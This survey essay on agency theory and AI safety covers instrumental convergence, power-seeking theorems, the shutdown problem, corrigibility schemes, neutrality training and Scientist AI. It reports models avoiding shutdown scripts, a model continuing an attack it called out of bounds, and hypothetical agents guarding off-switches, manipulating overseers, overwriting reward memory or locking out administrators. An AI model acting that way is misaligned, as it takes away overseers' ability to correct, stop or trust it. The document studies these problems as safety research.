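### Is agency a natural kind?

In a 2026 forum debate, Beard's *agency is not a natural kind* treated a natural kind as a category that reflects how the world is, not just what people find useful. Beard thinks such a category should have either a clear boundary or a clear property that comes in degrees, and that agency has neither. Beard compares agency to personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. For Parfit, whether someone is the same person as forty years ago is really a question about other facts, such as how their memories and character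 are connected over time. Similarly, Beard thinks questions about a system's agency are really about how it makes decisions and acts on them.

Even if Beard is right, a theory may still be possible. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which takes many forms and uses many mechanisms but has common principles, such as evolution. It suggests that different theories will probably cover different aspects of agency, and that a single elegant theory for agents with limited computing power is unlikely. A commenter objected that flaws in a theory usually point to a better one, as they did for Einstein, and that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author replied that this is a condition such a theory would have to meet, not evidence that one exists. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the search will fail.

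Beard also responds to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who argues that AI safety is inherently about goal-directed systems because people want AI to achieve goals for them, they worry about AI with bad goals, and stopping such AI is itself a goal. Beard replies that we can't infer what real systems will be like from our worries about goal-directed ones. People also manage institutions with vague mission statements, checks and balances, and social norms, so giving a system a precise objective may not be the only way to align it.

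Beard also worries that describing AI as goal-directed could help make it so, because descriptions of AI can end up in its training data or influence how developers train it. By contrast, when the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them, the warning was useful but had no effect on the uranium.

Kosoy's argument gives alignment researchers a reason to prefer some frames to others, though it doesn't show that agency is a natural kind. Researchers need to know which outcomes a system will keep bringing about when conditions change, and they can choose boundaries and variables that help them find out. Beard's warning still applies, because a researcher who needs to know whether a system pursues a goal shouldn't assume that it does.

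### A theory relative to a frame

The objection from frames rules out a single list of agents that holds whatever the observer chooses, but a theory could still give a definite answer for each system and frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency this way. The observer has to specify what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look and how the system maintains itself. Two systems can be compared only if the observer makes the same choices for both.

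A developer could abuse this to make a team of AI agents look harmless, by drawing the boundary around each member separately, or to make a system look aimless, by leaving out the variable it is trying to influence. An evaluator can guard against this by choosing the frame before seeing the results and repeating the analysis with other plausible frames. The choice of frame matters little unless the verdict changes, in which case the evaluator has learned which choice it depends on and can ask which frame suits the decision at hand.

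Even within a fixed frame, several goals will usually fit a system's behaviour. The theory should then give all of these goals and identify the actions that every one of them rules out. In the medical example, knowing that the AI will choose B in the new setting would be enough for a hospital worried only about A, even if nobody could say exactly what the AI was trying to achieve.

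## What the theory predicts about power-seeking and shutdown

Even when several goals fit a system's behaviour, they may all recommend some of the same actions. *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. Without knowing what the machine was for, people could tell that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such cables suit many purposes and are unlikely to arise by accident.

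In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied similar reasoning to AI. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) recounts his argument that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help to achieve a wide range of final goals. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources.

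Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity.

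### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the thesis into a theorem about Markov decision processes. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or move to a junction, from which it can go to any of three end states and stay there. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the best policy is to go to whichever of the four end states, including shutdown, has the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four.

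Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend" to do something if it is optimal for most rearrangements of any given reward function, so the theorem doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states, and shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the reward that an optimal agent could collect from then on, averaged over reward functions and scaled to a single step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A junction with three options has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Seeking power in this sense means keeping options open, which doesn't require taking options away from anyone else.

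The same reasoning applies to larger environments. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most ways of assigning rewards to situations therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual scoring rules.

The theorem assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can observe all of it, and that the agent's policy is optimal. It assigns rewards to states, so its count excludes functions that make a twitching robot optimal by assigning utility to its actions. It also gives every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

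### Objections to the count

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked how a rational AI would act if its desires were random. He found that it would have only biases towards certain actions. Clark reports that these include biases towards preserving its desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but Gallow found no bias towards survival.

Real systems don't have random goals. Thorstad stresses that an agent maximises its own reward function, not rearrangements of it. Suppose someone would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to their options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make them any more likely to commit a crime.

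Thorstad's most telling objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. An engineer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the small example, replacing shutdown with four idle modes would make one of them the best end state four times in seven. This figure assumes independent rewards, as did the original three in four. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would value the idle modes about equally must give up the assumption behind both figures. The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, just as judgements about agency depend on the observer's choice of variables.

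"Power" can also be too vague to predict much. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but notes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options. For example, it may be unclear whether money or a password gives an agent more power. The paper argues that the idea will predict more if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

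*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, on the grounds that an agent can't fail at a goal it has already abandoned. This argument may be right about what rationality requires. But a system that ranks possible futures by its current goal would still give a low rank to futures in which it pursues something else, so whether to expect goal preservation depends on how the system plans.

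### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the earlier requirement that the agent be optimal, which brought the theory closer to the systems people build. They showed that it is enough for a decision procedure to be retargetable, meaning that changing its parameters can direct it towards different outcomes. If more of those outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most parameter settings will lead the system to stay on. The result covers a wide range of decision procedures, but it still counts possible settings and doesn't identify which one a particular system has.

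Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed training directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume training gives the agent some reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour in every state it visited. The agent then reaches a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it has never visited.

Suppose an agent has learned a reward function that favours shutdown, a state it never visited in training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unvisited state, one the agent can keep returning to, does not change its performance in training. But a sufficiently patient agent with the new reward function will avoid shutdown. The more such states there are, the more reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If all the reward functions compatible with training are equally likely, the agent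 will probably avoid shutdown.

That last assumption is the weak point, as Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Trained systems also learn general features and apply them to new cases. As evidence that models understand such limits, Thorstad's other paper reports that GPT-4o, when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, said no and gave sensible reasons.

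What a model says is only weak evidence of what it would do. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 answered that its attack was out of bounds but continued it anyway. Thorstad is right that it's implausible to treat all goals as equally likely, but an engineer can't work out which goal a system has learned just by rejecting that assumption. Training on many kinds of shutdown request would help more than arguing for or against it.

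### The off-switch

An engineer might not need to know a system's goal if people could always turn it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An expected-utility maximiser rarely meets the second requirement. Suppose a machine values its future at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 4 if somebody does. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50%, so its expected utility is 7. Guarding the button cuts the chance to 10% and raises expected utility to 9.4, so the machine guards it. If it valued being shut down at 12 instead, it would try to get somebody to press the button. Only a machine that values the two futures exactly equally has no reason to interfere, and any slight improvement to one of them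 would give it a reason.

Thornley's first theorem generalises the example. It assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better outcomes, plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and doesn't mind interfering with the button for its own sake. It doesn't require full expected-utility maximisation. His second theorem adds the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, and shows that such an agent will rarely lack a preference about whether someone presses the button.

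Third, Thornley finds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button. For example, if a machine makes one paperclip an hour and values each hour's output at 90% of the previous hour's, all its future output is worth nine paperclips now. At 99%, it is worth 99 paperclips. Making an agent better at long projects may therefore also give it a stronger reason to prevent shutdown.

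### Paying the machine to accept shutdown

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong tried to create the exact balance artificially in *Corrigibility* (2015). They define a corrigible agent as one that allows shutdown, avoids deceiving its programmers, repairs its safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. Their method, utility indifference, gives the agent extra utility when someone presses the shutdown button, to offset what it loses by stopping. If a machine expects to make 10 paperclips by running and none after a press, it receives extra utility equal to 10 paperclips when the button is pressed.

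If this compensation is calculated badly, the machine can gain by getting the button pressed. Suppose a delivery of wire has a 50% chance of arriving, and the machine will make 20 paperclips if it arrives and none otherwise. If the compensation equals the average output in cases where nobody presses the button, the machine can arrange a press whenever the delivery fails. The cases without a press are then all successes, so the compensation rises to 20, and the machine gets 20 whatever happens.

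Designers can remove this incentive to fight over the button by basing the machine's reward for shutting down on what it would have made if nobody had pressed the button. But the machine then plans as though nobody will ever press it. If maintaining the button's wiring would mean making one fewer paperclip, the machine lets the wiring fail. If it builds a helper, it has no reason to give the helper an off-switch. The method doesn't meet the other requirements of corrigibility because it gives the machine no motive to keep the button working.

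### Treating the button as advice

Thorstad thinks the theorems leave out the information in a shutdown request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people could treat a shutdown request as a sign that its plan is dangerous.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled whether a machine would let a person switch it off, in what they called the off-switch game. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 6. If the machine waits for someone who knows which case applies and will stop only a harmful plan, the expected value is 8, so it leaves the switch alone. But if that person judges wrongly 30% of the time in each case, the expected value of waiting falls to 5, and the machine goes ahead. It also gains nothing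 by waiting if it is certain that the plan is good.

Clark argues that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem for an agent that treats its goal as settled. Such an agent might never harm humanity but still have an incentive to influence the few people who can override it. A system that adds up the welfare of millions would give very little weight to the harm of manipulating three officials. The argument applies only to an agent that has complete, consistent preferences and places no value on being corrected, and people could try to avoid building one.

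Experiments with models from 2025 give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Prompting them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Because the original instructions had told the models to finish the problems, the results show that an ordinary task can be reason enough to avoid shutdown, as Omohundro predicted, but not that the models have a general desire to survive.

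### Having no preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) avoids the need for an exact balance by giving up completeness. A trajectory is one possible "life" of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley's agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes. He defines preference by behaviour, so the agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

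Such an agent might seem likely to resist shutdown at random. But in realistic situations, each action leaves some chance of every length, so the agent is choosing between gambles. Consider a misaligned agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer run more likely:

| Action | Stops after one step | Stops after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
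| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length, so the agent allows it.

The proof also requires that the agent won't give anything up to change the odds between options when it has no preference between them. For example, someone who doesn't care which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel picks won't bribe the seller to bias it. So the agent never gives anything up to make one length likelier than another, which Thornley calls neutrality. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. Because this holds for many goals, developers wouldn't first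 have to teach the agent exactly what people want. But neutrality prevents resistance only when resisting would leave the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none.

The agent's neutrality also has a drawback. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that not paying taxes would make them richer whether or not they go to jail. Thornley answers such comparisons by arguing that taxpayers prefer freedom to jail, whereas his agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. The agent is therefore not inconsistent, but people may still want the results of a longer run. Thorstad imagines a grid where pressing a button gives the agent time to collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins there are.

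### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* showed that simple agents could learn to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins well. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tried the method on neural-network agents and on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each agent faced the same situation 32 times without knowing which lengths it had already chosen, and received less reward each time it repeated a length. The best strategy was therefore to choose a length at random, then do as well as possible within it.

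In new grids, the neural-network agents collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than agents with ordinary rewards, depending on the training algorithm. This measure doesn't count coins that an agent missed by choosing a shorter run.

The language models chose between labelled options in written scenarios. In some new scenarios, delaying shutdown would raise their expected score but lower their score for any given length of time before shutdown.

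| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Scenarios where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Training had involved no gambles, so the second and third rows show that the models applied what they had learned to a new kind of choice. But a neutral agent should never give up score to delay shutdown, and the models still did so roughly a quarter of the time. Llama also overgeneralized and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every length. Neither model carried out a long task or faced a real shutdown.

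Successor agents also remain a problem. In a reply to a reader of the forum post *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers concedes that a neutral agent would create other agents if doing so seemed worthwhile for every possible length of time before shutdown. Exact copies would also be neutral, and the agent wouldn't use resources to hide them, so people should find them easier to notice.

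### What an engineer could use

These results call for different precautions and make different demands on the system:

| Result | What an engineer could do | What it assumes about the system |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's 2019 theorem | Check which lasting outcomes shutdown would rule out | An optimal policy |
| Retargetability | Check whether small changes in training could produce other goals | Changing its parameters can redirect it |
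| Krakovna and Kramar's theorem | Include varied shutdown requests in training | Optimal pursuit of a learned reward, with all compatible rewards equally likely |
| Thornley's theorems | Avoid relying on an exact balance, and test more carefully as planning horizons grow | Consistent preferences and backward planning |
| Neutrality | Measure whether the system pays to change when it stops | No preference between lengths, and no paying to shift the odds between them |

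Departures from the ideal matter less for the warnings about shutdown resistance than for the safeguard of making systems neutral about shutdown. If guarding its off-switch is the best action, a system that chooses the best action nine times in ten will still usually guard it. But neutrality at that same rate means the system will sometimes resist, and even a much lower failure rate would lead to some resistance over thousands of runs.

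## Using theories of agency to design and check AI systems

Besides using theories of agency to train systems to be neutral about shutdown, developers could use them to detect unintended goals, find out what effects a system expects its actions to have, build capable systems that aren't agents, and limit the agency of systems that are.

### An alarm for unintended goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain how an unintended goal can stay hidden. A trainer teaches a bear cub to do tricks by giving it fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it realises it can just take the fish. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so a system that wants high reward might likewise stop doing what people ask and overwrite the number. Until it can reach that memory, it behaves just like a system that wants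 to help.

A measure such as maximum entropy goal-directedness could raise an alarm during training if "a high number in the reward memory" began to predict the system's behaviour better than "the user's request carried out". The developer would need:

- a list of variables that includes the reward memory, since nobody can score a goal about a variable that isn't in the model;
- a list of candidate goals, both intended and unintended;
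- test situations in which those goals call for different actions, such as a simulated computer where the system can reach the memory;
- a threshold for the alarm.

A system that becomes more capable may score higher for many goals at once, so the threshold for an alarm should be based on how an unintended goal's score compares with the intended goal's. The threshold also has to allow for chance. A developer who checked 50 unintended goals at 1,000 points in training would make 50,000 comparisons, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce about 50 false alarms.

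MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on a grid of 40 squares, where they knew every variable. Nobody has a complete list of variables for a language-model agent running on a server, and the measure can't detect a goal that nobody thought to test for.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do without a list of goals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives Winer's view of the plan. Researchers would detect new structure in a network as it forms during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of how the network behaves. They would then combine this estimate with a description of the inputs the network will receive to calculate a probability of catastrophic failure. Developers could train the network to reduce that probability.

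Estimating a model's failure rate from its learned algorithm would help most with rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only about a 1% chance of including an example. An estimate based on the algorithm wouldn't need one. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still lacks estimators that work on a wide enough range of networks, and somebody would still have to define catastrophic failure.

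Training a network to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe is also risky, because a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Bengio and colleagues retell the story of a factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was for the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. Similarly, the network might learn to lower the estimate without lowering the actual risk. A second detector that played no part in training would be more likely to catch this.

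### Finding out what an agent expects

Suppose a language-model agent asks permission to run a command and assures the administrator that the backups will survive. If the administrator could recover the agent's estimate of the probability that they will survive, they could compare it with what the agent said. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a way to recover this estimate by offering the agent pairs of bets and observing which one it chooses.

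The experiment involved only 20 states. A server with 100 settings, each either on or off, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, which is too many for anyone to recover a complete model state by state. The administrator could limit the questions to the backups, but would still have to know that the agent was trying to win the bet, because an agent with something to hide might bet misleadingly.

Asking a system in words what it believes is easier, but its answer may not match its beliefs. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial solution, in which a system states the intermediate claims behind its answer and gives a probability for each.

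For example, the system might estimate a 50% chance that a command touches only temporary files, and a 90% chance that the backups survive if so and 30% if not. The overall chance of survival should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. If the system's answer is 90%, either the answer or the explanation is wrong. Training would penalise such inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might also contain beliefs that it can't express in words, so an auditor could miss them.

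Even a perfect readout of a model's beliefs would solve only part of the problem, because a model may do things it believes are not allowed. Mythos 5, for example, continued an attack that it described, when asked, as out of bounds.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent hidden goals rather than detect them. Their 2025 paper traces unintended goals to two features of current training. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the effects of its outputs, which encourages it to pursue effects. Training on human writing teaches it to imitate people, who have goals such as staying alive and sometimes deceive one another. As an alternative, the paper proposes Scientist AI, a system whose central component predicts but doesn't act.

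The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, gives the example of a predictor assigning a probability of 0.05 to "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". Two training rules are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals.

One rule, contextualisation, separates facts from things people have said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The training data record that the company said this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Similarly, a plea not to be switched off would be recorded as something somebody wrote, and the predictor would learn to explain it rather than imitate it.

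The other rule, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict a match's result accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. A predictor rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have a similar reason to make them come true. Training it only on a fixed set of past data removes that reward. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

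Could such a predictor acquire a harmful goal by accident? The 2026 paper proves a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

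Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. If a harmful plan required the predictor to underestimate the risk on 20 occasions, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, all 20 would occur with probability 10^−20. But the errors might not be independent, since a network that had somehow acquired a hidden goal could make all 20 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that predictors with such coordinated errors would still be rare, and that nothing in the training would reward the coordination.

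That reply depends on C, which the theorem assumes is limited and the paper argues is small. The argument most needs evidence here, because nobody fully understands why training favours some kinds of network over others. LawZero agrees that its assumptions need testing. The 2026 paper also sets out what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The bound covers only dangers from the predictor's own hidden goals, not ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse.

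To reduce misuse, software around the predictor would check each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The software then has the predictor estimate the chance of serious harm if that answer is released and if it isn't. If releasing it carries a 30% chance of harm, the software withholds it.

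### The predictor in a loop

A few lines of code could turn the predictor into an agent. A program could list possible commands, ask how likely each is to achieve some goal, run the best one, add the result to its records and start again. Suppose the goal is that "sudo" access on a server should still be blocked next week, and the predictor gives these estimates:

| Command | Chance that access is still blocked next week | Chance of serious harm |
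|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% | 0.1% |
| Change the settings | 90% | 0.1% |
| Change the settings and lock out the other administrators | 97% | 20% |

The program would lock out the administrators. The predictor has no goal, but together the program and predictor choose actions for their effects and would choose differently if those effects changed. The combined system therefore passes the causal test for agents that Kenton and colleagues proposed. It would also seek power whenever that made success more likely.

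Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from building such a loop, and they leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to other work. Their design puts any agency the system needs into code that people can read, and uses the predictor to block dangerous actions. With a 1% limit on the chance of harm, the program in the example would only change the settings. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that a Scientist AI could in principle guard any agent in this way, however its developers built it.

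The veto covers only the harms designers have listed. Small risks also add up over many actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Someone who wants a more effective agent can also remove the veto.

The objection is correct about the whole system, but the separation still lets an administrator read and change the goal, which is a line of code in the loop. In an ordinary language-model agent, the goal may be spread across the network's weights, where nobody knows how to find it.

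### Shorter horizons and narrower jobs

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into three properties that come in degrees: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (what a system is able to do). The system it proposes, Scientist AI, limits the last two. A developer who needs an agent could limit them less severely by giving it a short planning horizon, a narrow job, or few permissions.

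Thornley's result that patient agents will sacrifice more to control a shutdown button suggests that giving an agent a short time horizon would reduce its incentive to interfere with the button. An agent that counts only the next hour's results gains nothing by preventing a shutdown tomorrow. But it also has no reason to spend a minute making a backup that has a 5% chance of saving 100 minutes of work next week, even though the backup would save five minutes on average. The developer could tell it to make backups, but would also have to foresee every other precaution of this kind.

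A short horizon would also make the agent's expectations harder to infer, because the betting method reveals no probabilities if an agent cares only about its next action. A series of short runs can still carry out a long plan if each run passes notes to the next.

Narrow goals may not be safe either. Bengio and colleagues point out that a machine told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could succeed completely by eliminating all life. Restricting the goal therefore does little to make a system safe unless developers also restrict the means.

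In *Bounded Alignment*, the computer scientist Minai (2025) argues that such restrictions make general-purpose agents useless. Even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need to act without constant guidance, set its own sub-goals, and revise its plans when something unexpected happened. Without these abilities, it would make bad choices or keep asking for instructions, but they would also let it disobey and deceive. Minai concludes that complete alignment is impossible even in principle. He would settle for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people and trained animals.

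Minai is right that there is a trade-off, but he exaggerates how much autonomy ordinary jobs require. A robot waiter has to improvise when a customer drops a glass, but it doesn't need internet access or the ability to rewrite its own software. To choose sensible limits, a developer would need to know how much work an agent could do under each one. For example, an experimenter could run the same agent on the same tasks with horizons of an hour, a day and a week, and record the tasks it completed and its attempts to avoid shutdown.

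### Is a general theory worth pursuing?

Each of these methods uses a piece of theory, but researchers disagree about whether alignment needs a deeper account of what agents are. Agent foundations, the field that seeks such an account, is small. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned conference for about 35 people.

Supporters of a general theory of agency worry that tests on today's systems will mislead people about stronger ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more pessimistic, and expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like their current understanding (Bensinger, tanagrabeast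 and colleagues, *The Problem*, 2025). Both views are reasons to want principles that hold at every level of ability, but neither shows that a theory of agency would supply them.

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends working on a theory of agency without experiments. Altair studies agents by reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard to see what an experiment would add. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He compares his work to the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a good definition of a computer, they could prove what any computer can and can't do, whatever it is made of. Much of the theory of quantum computing was also developed before quantum computers were built.

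One reader from outside the field objected that a theory of agents can be tested on people and current AI models, and that if it applies to neither, there is little reason to trust it about something stronger. The reader added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test.

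Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after more than three years he doesn't have one to test yet. That is reasonable at an early stage, but wanting such predictions is hard to reconcile with his post, which says that existing models don't display what he is trying to understand. If they don't, predictions about them can't confirm the theory.

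The history of computing also supports Altair's argument less than he suggests. He wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Turing's success shows that theory can come before experiment, but not that researchers can count on finding a theory for a particular practical purpose.

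The critics sometimes overstate their case too. Cole Wyeth, who works on universal intelligence, told Showell that he had made the testable prediction that language models should approximate AIXI's ideal predictor reasonably well without extra training. He said they apparently do, though he called the link to agent foundations loose.

Trained networks may also be too irregular for neat theorems. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of theoretical work, expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to prove that a capable network contains a distinct goal and planner. It matters less for theorems about behaviour, because the proof that general agents have world models does not depend on how an agent is organised internally.

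Experiments have produced usable results faster than theory has. The UK AI Security Institute found the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions without a new theory of agency. But the institute's replays left the model's goal uncertain, and it is unclear how a stronger model would behave. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. The question applies equally to experimenters who draw conclusions about superintelligence from current models.

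Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to develop Scientist AI, according to LawZero, before anyone has established whether a general theory of goal-directed intelligence is achievable. Scientist AI's safety case is largely theoretical, but the money is for building this particular design, and its predictor can be tested without settling what an agent is.

### When proofs become cheap

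AI systems that prove theorems could change the balance between theory and experiment. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post from around the start of 2025, predicted that these systems would soon write excellent proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The hard part would then be posing good questions, so the post advised each alignment theorist to prepare a list of 100 to 1,000 questions.

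When the author began learning Lean, they found that nobody had yet written Lean definitions for most of the objects the questions would be about, including probabilistic networks and Nash equilibria (the stable outcomes of game theory). Writing them soon became too large a project for one undergraduate.

AI has since become very good at proving well-defined statements. Bertozzi, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in a survey that mathematical research also involves choosing questions and developing definitions and conjectures. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his own whose proof was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it.

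Reports from alignment theorists fit this picture, though they are few and informal. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum discussion that began in March 2026, one theorist said that AI models were good at finding known facts and writing code, and could occasionally complete a dense but conceptually simple proof, but were almost always useless for anything new. The theorist was still testing more recent models, and had found them better at what earlier models already did fairly well. In *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, a researcher thought AI could help turn ideas into formal definitions if it stopped inventing fake proofs. Lean addresses this problem by rejecting any proof with a faulty step.

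The difficulty in agent foundations has always been with definitions more than proofs. For example, the question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure still has no precise statement. A theorem-proving system can't settle a question that hasn't been stated precisely, but it could speed up the search for a better statement. A researcher could propose a definition of "agent" and have the system look for a proof that a rock satisfies it. If the system found one, the researcher would know within hours that the definition was too loose. The researcher would still have to decide that a rock shouldn't count as an agent, and whether a thermostat should.
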